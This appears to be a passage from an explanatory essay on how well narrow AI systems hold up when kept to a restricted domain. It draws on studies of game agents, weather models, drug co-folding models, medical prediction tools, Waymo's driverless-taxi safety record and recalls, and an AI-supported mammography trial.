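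The largest of the poker games was a simplified version in which the agent could face 5,531 situations. The agent lost an average of 0.09 per hand when it had all its options, 0.63 when options were removed at random, and 3.00 when the attacker chose which to remove. In a smaller poker game, Kujur made the random deletions affect exactly as many situations as the attacker's did. The agent still lost 1.03 per hand with random deletions and 2.32 with chosen ones, so the number of deletions does not explain the difference.

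In a chase on a five-by-five grid, an agent had to reach a goal before a predator caught it. Forbidding the agent ever to move up made no difference, because it took another route. When the attacker could choose a different move to delete in each position, the agent's average reward fell from 0.70 to −0.58.

Kujur's attacker controls the environment, which gives it far more power than the Go adversaries had. In one poker variant, Kujur trained the agent for longer under the same deletions, and it did not recover. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from the game becoming harder, rather than from the kind of failure to generalise seen in Go.

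The result still matters to engineers who restrict an agent's actions for safety. Removing actions can lower a fixed system's worst-case performance, although removing inputs from its domain can't. An airline agent that can't issue refunds may do fine by passing those customers to a clerk. But if it can't cancel a duplicate booking in the minutes before the fare becomes non-refundable, it may have no good alternative.

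## Weather, protein and hospital models tested outside their training data

Go programs lost because opponents steered them into positions that were missing from their training games. Models of weather, drug molecules and patients can also encounter cases that were rare in their training data, even without an opponent. Researchers test for this by leaving one kind of case out of training, by sorting test cases by their similarity to the training examples, or by using a model in a new place. The models in these tests are narrow and perform excellently on average, so the results bear directly on premise 2, that fixing a domain keeps the inputs a model receives in use similar to those in its training data.

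### Storms stronger than any in training

A physics-based weather model uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its current state. An AI weather model learns from past weather to predict the whole atmosphere a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. Its training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. AI models run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based ones and often have better average scores.

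Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, withheld the strongest cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. For one version of the model, they removed every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly every cyclone in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of five. For another version, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong storms, to check whether having less data could explain any failure. For two more versions, they removed the strong storms of a single ocean. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on Category 5 storms from 2018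 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hPa.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed everywhere | Strengthening slows near 988 hPa and barely gets past 980 |
| Strong storms removed from the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic only | In the ocean concerned, well below 970 hPa for many storms, but usually less accurate than with all the data |

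The failure was serious for Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in one day in 2023. Almost all forecasts from the first two versions reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and kept it above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on that version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

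The usual tests did not reveal this. The version trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and it predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare. AI models can also get a path wrong when it is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly.

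### Learning from other parts of the world

FourCastNet could partly make up for missing storms in one ocean by training on storms from another. On three of the 13 Category 5 storms in the Western Pacific, the version trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as the version trained on all the data. The version trained without any strong tropical storms had still seen many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help in the same way. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, while storms further from the equator draw theirs from contrasts between warm and cold air, so their winds and pressures are related differently. To be useful, a training example had to work like the new storm, not just have similarly low pressure.

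*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines AI forecasts of extreme rainfall around Dubai in April 2024, when the area received an average of 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest figure for that area in the models' training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm, while FuXi forecast less than 33 mm.

A model could forecast such a record by extrapolating from weaker storms in the same place, or by drawing on equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. They found evidence only for translocation. Storms of the same type had dropped as much rain or more on other parts of the Northern Hemisphere during the training years. The evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment, because retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without those storms would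 have taken too much computing. Instead, they trained an existing model further on altered data and traced which parts of the map could influence its forecast for Dubai. They also found that the models often forecast the world's heaviest rain poorly even when the training data included comparable events, so a few similar examples don't guarantee a good forecast.

This complicates the case for restricting training data, because a model with a narrow job can still need examples from well outside the place where it will work. Training a model for Atlantic storms only on Atlantic data, for example, would exclude the Pacific storms that could prepare it for an Atlantic storm stronger than any on record.

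### Record heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking local weather can test a model outside its training data without researchers having to withhold any. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) divided the world's land into grid cells and looked for 2020 readings more extreme than any in the same cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They then compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

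Across all conditions, GraphCast and FuXi usually beat HRES on temperature, and all three AI models beat it on wind. On record-breaking weather, HRES beat all three at nearly every forecast length, and the gap was largest in forecasts only a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts were capped near the old maximum. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

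Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that much of this gap comes from comparing two different kinds of forecast. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 34°C or 40°C, and the local record is 38°C. The three AI models learned to minimise the average squared error, which here means forecasting 37°C. A model trained this way would never forecast a record in these conditions, even if it had learned the odds perfectly. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, either 34°C or 40°C, so it forecasts records about as often as they happen.

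Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, here 50 or more, that shows the range of possible outcomes. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. During the heatwave of July 2022, all the physics-based forecasts for London were still too cool 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave the actual temperature a substantial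 chance.

A standard statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based ensemble's past errors, removed some of its disadvantage. The correction improved the ensemble's Brier score for records by 14% and cut the share of records that exceeded every forecast to between 9% and 16%.

The result also depends on which data are treated as the true temperature. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the European Centre's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI ensembles clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against the operational analysis, which had also been part of their training data. The results were mixed when scored against ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some hours. The AI ensembles did better again, by 7% to 19%, when scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, although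 about half of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast.

Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same history. But for heat in 2022, the AI ensembles did no worse than the physics-based one. Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable, and they don't claim that AI models can extrapolate. Predicting a local heat record doesn't necessarily require extrapolation, because a temperature that London has never had is ordinary in many other places. Translocation may therefore explain some of the success.

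Tropical cyclones remain harder to forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on storms from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better for about 90% of the 41 storms scored. But it underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference winds. A newer system, WeatherNext Cyclones, learns from a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that it predicts intensity better than specialised regional models, and that its track forecasts have a lead-time advantage of more than a day over the best global models. This suggests that better training examples can correct much of the weakness in intensity forecasts, but it doesn't show how the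 system would handle a storm stronger than any in its database.

### Drug molecules in familiar proteins

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on the surface of a protein, and chemists designing them need to know exactly how the molecule sits there. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the molecule's position together. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 0.2 nanometres of its true position in 80.5% of cases on PoseBusters, a standard test.

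Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, asked how much of this success depends on similar cases in the training data. They collected 2,600 experimental structures released after September 2021, when the training data of four leading models ended. They scored each structure from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the closest training example, multiplying the overlap between the two pockets by the overlap between the two molecules' positions and chemical features. For example, an 80% pocket match and a 50% molecule match give a score of 40.

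All four models did worse as similarity to the training data fell, regardless of the size of the molecule or pocket. The pattern also held when Škrinjar and colleagues grouped similar structures and kept only one from each group, so a few heavily studied protein families can't explain it. Molecules with more than 100 close relatives in the training data accounted for most of the successes at low similarity. The models usually predicted the right pocket and its general shape, but not how an unfamiliar molecule sits in it.

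The unfamiliar cases were not inherently harder. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a physics-based program the protein's true shape, it placed molecules about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data. This was only a check on the test, since chemists don't have the true shape in advance. When they gave the program a shape predicted by AlphaFold 3, it also did worse on unfamiliar cases. Copying the molecule's position from the closest training example did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 on highly similar cases, when judged by position alone.

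A high score on the standard test, PoseBusters, is therefore weak evidence about new drugs, because 87% of its structures have a similarity above 50. Testing only on structures released after training doesn't solve this, because experimenters keep studying the same proteins with related molecules. Boltz-2 learned from more than 25,000 additional structures, which made more of the test cases familiar but brought no discernible improvement on those that stayed unfamiliar. Another version, Boltz-1x, guides its predictions with physical rules, such as keeping atoms from overlapping. This fixed most of the physically impossible structures but left the dependence on similarity unchanged.

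Close resemblance to a training example can also mislead a model. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered proteins and molecules in ways that should change how they fit together, and the models' predictions were often inconsistent with physics. Škrinjar and colleagues note that the models failed to account for mutations in the pocket that should have disrupted binding. In one of Škrinjar and colleagues' own examples, all four models built part of a molecule as its mirror image even though the input specified the correct form, perhaps because the mirror image more closely resembled the nearest training example.

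Such errors count against premise 1 if "resembles" means "looks similar to". A mutated pocket may differ from a training example by a few atoms, and those atoms may determine whether the drug binds. A restriction helps only if it keeps inputs similar to the training data in the features that determine the answer.

### X-rays that reveal their hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports an early example of models using the wrong features. Networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three institutions, learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. This helps them score well when one hospital has many more pneumonia patients than another, but it doesn't show whether an individual patient's lungs are diseased.

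A network can score well above chance by identifying the hospital instead of the disease. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images from hospital A, 300 of them with pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, 20 of them with pneumonia. The network gives every image from A the same risk score and every image from B the same lower one. Researchers often measure such systems by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. This network would score 0.76 on the test set, but only 0.5 on images from a third hospital, because it would give them all the same risk score.

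Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection with it. For example, the mark of a particular X-ray machine predicts pneumonia only while that machine serves the sicker patients. Fluid in the lungs is a better guide because pneumonia causes it in every hospital.

Testing a network on held-back images from the hospitals that supplied its training data doesn't show whether it relies on the lungs or on signs of which X-ray machine was used. Suppose engineers train ten networks on the same X-rays, changing only the random starting numbers. All ten reach 90% accuracy on the held-back images, but some rely mostly on the lungs and others mostly on the machine. At a new hospital, one might get 88% right and another 60%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification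 Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Neither the training data nor the usual test determines which rule a network learns, so choosing the network with the highest test score doesn't help engineers find a dependable one. They also need to test the networks on images for which the rules give different answers, such as images from a hospital that contributed nothing to training.

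### A sepsis alarm in four health systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their hospital records. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. When researchers tested it at different hospitals, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

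One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the order partly reflects that suspicion. The sign is also inconsistent across hospitals, because they differ in how readily their doctors prescribe antibiotics.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that addressed several of the criticisms and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had made this adjustment. The new version did better than the old one in all four systems, where the old one's AUC had ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alarm threshold to catch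 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Risk score, out of 100, that sets off the alarm | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The same risk score meant different things at different sites, even though they all used the same software for the same job. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its alarm would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases. Even at Michigan's own threshold, about 87 of every 100 patients the alarm flagged did not have sepsis. The study left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients became ill within the first hour, before a blood count was available. These figures measure how well the model predicts sepsis, not whether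 its alarms help patients.

The second version of Epic's model is better evidence for restricting the domain, because each hospital adjusted it to its own patients and could then choose its own threshold. But Epic also changed the type of model, so it's unclear from the comparison how much of the improvement came from local adjustment. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital run its own tests. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

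### Warnings of unfamiliar inputs

A model that fails on unfamiliar inputs is much less dangerous if something flags those inputs first. Premise 3 depends on such a warning, and the cyclone experiment shows why a simple one may not work. Engineers could compare each input with the range of values in the training data. But some of the failed forecasts started a day before the storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, when it was still within that range. Others started after the pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, but an alarm that checked only pressure, worldwide, would have missed them because storms outside the tropics often had pressures that low. To catch these, the alarm would have needed to check pressure and latitude together.

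In Dubai, the wind and humidity were each within the range the area had seen before, but their combination was new and carried an unprecedented amount of moisture northwards. GraphCast and AIFS still produced good forecasts, which an alarm sensitive enough to detect the new combination would have cast doubt on. Unfamiliar conditions alone don't show that a model is wrong, so an alarm for them may stop good predictions along with bad ones.

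For co-folding models, similarity to the training data predicts failure well, but Škrinjar and colleagues needed the molecule's true position to calculate their similarity score, and a chemist with a new molecule doesn't know it. Using the predicted position instead could be falsely reassuring, because a model that wrongly copies a training example will predict a position very similar to the one in that example.

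The chemist can instead use the model's confidence score. Škrinjar and colleagues tested how well these scores separate right predictions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each so that guessing would be correct half the time. Boltz-1's score was correct in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on similarity to the training data, and the other three models' scores stayed below 75%. Each model also needed its own cut-off, from 0.75 for Chai-1 to 0.99 for Protenix, and the researchers chose these cut-offs using the known correct answers. When a model produced 25 candidate structures for a case, the one it ranked first was usually not much better than one picked at random.

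The scores sorted right predictions from wrong ones about as well on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones, but fewer predictions on unfamiliar cases are right to begin with, so those that pass are less likely to be right. Suppose a score correctly sorts 75% of right predictions and 75% of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 predictions are right, the chemist accepts 60 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so about 92% of the accepted predictions are right. If only 20 are right, the chemist accepts 15 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so about 43% are right.

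Weather ensembles come closest to a usable warning. In three-day forecasts for 2022, about 97 heat records occurred for every 100 that WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied, measured against the operational analysis. For the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, about 148 occurred for every 100 implied. A city could therefore decide in advance to open cooling centres whenever the AI ensemble gives a record a 20% chance, and know roughly how often it would do so needlessly. Forecasters can check such probabilities against the weather within days and notice if they start to drift, whereas a chemist may wait months for an experiment to show whether a predicted structure was right.

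## Driverless taxis and screening tools in service

A company that operates an AI system can keep it away from cases it is likely to get wrong, or have a person step in when one arises. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, does both. Its operating conditions are unusually explicit, and regulators have documented many of the occasions when they were not enough.

### Where and when the cars may drive

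State permits set the outer boundary of Waymo's domain in California. Until November 2025, its driverless cars could operate in the north of the state only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, and in the south mainly within Los Angeles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then approved the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports. Waymo has not always used its permissions immediately. The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* reports that the state allowed its cars on freeways in 2024, but that the company had no immediate plans to offer freeway rides. It launched them in 2025.

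Waymo restricts its cars more tightly than its permits do. It can use its maps to exclude particular roads and its weather controls to keep cars away from places where a storm makes driving risky. These limits are meant to satisfy premise 2, that the inputs in use continue to resemble those in training.

Premise 3, that the system stays inside its domain or someone notices when it leaves, depends on both the car and remote staff. A level 4 vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe stop without a human driver. When the software can't interpret a scene, it can also send a question to a remote agent, who looks at the scene and replies with information or advice but doesn't drive the car.

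### The crash record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their number of crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages. The intervals leave out uncertainty in the expected number, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater.

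| Worst result of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The improvement is largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. It had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. Rear-end crashes fell by much less, from an expected 169 to 88, and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

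| Area | Million miles | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |

Waymo's rate varies by less than a factor of two between cities, while the human rate varies by more than a factor of three. So the percentages differ mainly because some cities are more dangerous for human drivers. Waymo's steady rate is good evidence for premise 2, at least for ordinary city driving. Atlanta has different roads and traffic from the older cities, and the cars did about as well there.

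### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers build their benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven, both covering passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where the company operates. They weight the crash rate in each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. If its cars do most of their miles downtown, the downtown crash rate counts for most of the benchmark.

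Police never hear about many minor crashes, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. The researchers therefore raise the human figure for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers falls from 1,024 to about 696 and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%, so the finding that Waymo has fewer injury crashes doesn't depend on it. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries don't use the adjustment.

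The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, comes a little closer to a comparison with good drivers in new cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

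Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the study's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes. The latest figures come from much the same method, applied to nearly five times the distance.

Waymo's employees did these analyses, but the company publishes its list of crashes with their federal report numbers, so outsiders can check the analyses. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the most serious crashes up to mid-2025. The crash it considered most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, quoted by Waymo (2026), thinks the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions. Critics cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads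 that the company has already mapped. Catastrophic crashes are also rare, which makes it difficult to draw conclusions about them.

The first objection matters less for the comparison, because the human drivers in the benchmark drove on the same kinds of street, but it matters a great deal for applying the 82% figure elsewhere. The data for both Waymo and the human drivers exclude freeways, where Waymo has had some of its most persistent trouble.

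### Deaths and the mileage problem

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. At that rate, the chance that a fleet covers *m* million miles without a death is

e^(−0.0109*m*).

This probability falls to 5% when *m* is 275. If a fleet covered 275 million miles without a death, we could therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. This is the rule of three again, applied to miles instead of trials.

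Waymo was adding more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026. It still hasn't met the standard, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another vehicle. Later that year a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, and another vehicle then struck and killed him. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

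Each death raises the distance needed, to 435 million miles after one, 578 million after two and 711 million after three. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 711 million miles around the middle of 2028, which would be enough only if nobody else died.

These calculations are rough and unfair to Waymo. The national rate counts each death once, even though the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so attributing a whole death to every Waymo present is too strict. The national rate also covers rural roads and freeways, which Waymo's record mostly doesn't. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

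Serious injuries provide evidence sooner because they are much more common than deaths. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a fleet would need to drive only about 14 million miles without one to show a lower rate. But a system could avoid nearly all ordinary crashes and still have some rare fault that kills several people at once. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, which Waymo would need about 42 years to drive at its 2026 pace.

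The software would not stay the same for 42 years. Waymo adds up miles from all its releases, which gives a fair picture of the service but little information about the latest version. One release with a fault that a child could have spotted was in wide use for about nine weeks in the autumn of 2025. At the fleet's rate of 2 million miles a week, it covered some 18 million miles. Human drivers at the national rate would have caused about 0.2 deaths over that distance, so no count of deaths could have shown whether the release was safe.

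### Cars that passed stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software already did this, and it was also designed to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes concluded that a waiting Waymo was blocking the bus, and the car moved off while children might still be crossing. Waymo explains this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator.

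A school bus on a city street is clearly within the stated conditions. The feature that caused the problem had been in place for some time without doing harm, and it failed only when engineers changed the part that supplied its input. Drexler's chains of bounded services have the same weakness, since a change to one service can make the next one fail.

Austin's school district counted 19 cases of Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passing stopped school buses, one of them while a student was still in the road (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17 and issued a formal recall in December. The district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The district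 wanted Waymo to restrict the domain by keeping the cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo relied on the software repair.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a January 2026 incident in Austin. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan a query asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had done what premise 3 requires, and the mistake was the agent's. Human drivers on that street did no better, since five other vehicles also passed the bus.

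NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair date. It has not yet said whether they had the same cause. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*), so later changes may have worked.

### A power cut and a queue of questions

A widespread power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, and Waymo's cars stopped in traffic, causing gridlock, as International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* recounts. The cars were on approved streets, and engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights and programmed the cars to treat them as four-way stops.

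The company said afterwards that the cars sometimes sent requests to a remote agent to confirm what their sensors had detected. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waited in the road for replies. The company said the cars still crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights that day. It planned to send them information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less help.

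Remote help can work well for years and then be overwhelmed in an afternoon, because a small staff is enough only while the cars need help at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer. About eight agents, all constantly busy, can keep up. If a power cut makes every car send a request every two minutes, the company needs 250 agents. A storm or a faulty software release can also give all the cars the same problem at once. Stopping is also less safe when hundreds of cars do it together, since they may block fire engines as well as other traffic.

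### Water that the sensors detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car but did not stop it. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek, and that crews recovered it four days later.

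A warning of unfamiliar input would not have helped here, because the car already had one but lacked a safe response to it. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and narrowed their domain as an immediate repair, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It changed its maps and weather controls to keep the cars away from fast roads when those roads might flood, while it worked on better software.

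In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Narrowing the domain in this way is quick and needs no retraining, but someone has to predict which streets will flood, and a street that is within the permitted conditions in the morning can be outside them by evening.

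### Closed lanes on open freeways

Waymo had recently added freeways to its domain when its cars began entering closed construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such incidents in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs that the software did not recognise. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven passed between the cones marking a closed lane because the software did not recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. A passenger in one Bay Area incident told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that the car sped up with police in the distance and that he thought he was going to die.

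Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software, improved its tracking of planned closures and resumed freeway service on June 25. Eight more cars entered closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the next recall in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo narrowed the scope of operation on November 6, but three days later three more cars drove into a coned-off construction zone.

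On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too. None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the repair when it announced the recall on November 20.

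Closed lanes are the hardest of these cases for the theory of domain restriction. The freeway was approved, the weather was fine and construction zones are common. But the edge of the permitted area had moved overnight, and only cones, signs and a parked truck marked the new one. Unless somebody updates the map in time, the car must recognise such a boundary itself, so the restriction depends on the same learned ability whose failings it was supposed to make up for.

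Restricting where a car can drive can also leave it stuck. In April 2024, before Waymo's cars could use Bay Area freeways without a human driver, one of them pulled over behind cones near a freeway ramp in San Francisco. Five more Waymos and several human drivers followed it in. The company told The San Francisco Standard that the car couldn't reroute because the only other way out was the freeway (*Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*, 2024). The game-playing agents in Kujur's experiments similarly lost reward when one of their moves was removed at a bad moment.

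The second recall of November 2026 concerned a collision in May, before which a Waymo had correctly stopped at a police officer's hand signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and when the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that the software did not retain an instruction after losing sight of the person who gave it. The company completed an update on November 6.

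In each of these cases the car was in a city and on a kind of road that its operators had approved. The failures came from situations within those limits that the software handled badly. Most involved a temporary instruction from other people, given with a stop arm, a cone or a raised hand. Such instructions are rare in ordinary driving, and obeying one often means not doing something the road itself seems to allow.

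A simple count of incidents would be misleading. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because the company had put many more cars on the road, while its crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Some incidents would also be hard for any driver to avoid. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a Santa Monica school (NHTSA, 2026). The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

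### Mammograms with a radiologist behind every reading

Medical screening is easier to restrict to a narrow domain than driving, because the patient holds still, the machine takes the same views each time and nobody needs an answer within a second. Unlike driverless taxis, screening tools have also been tested in a large randomised trial.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested whether software could be used to select which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and marks on suspicious areas in the highest-scoring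 mammograms, but they alone decided whom to call back.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
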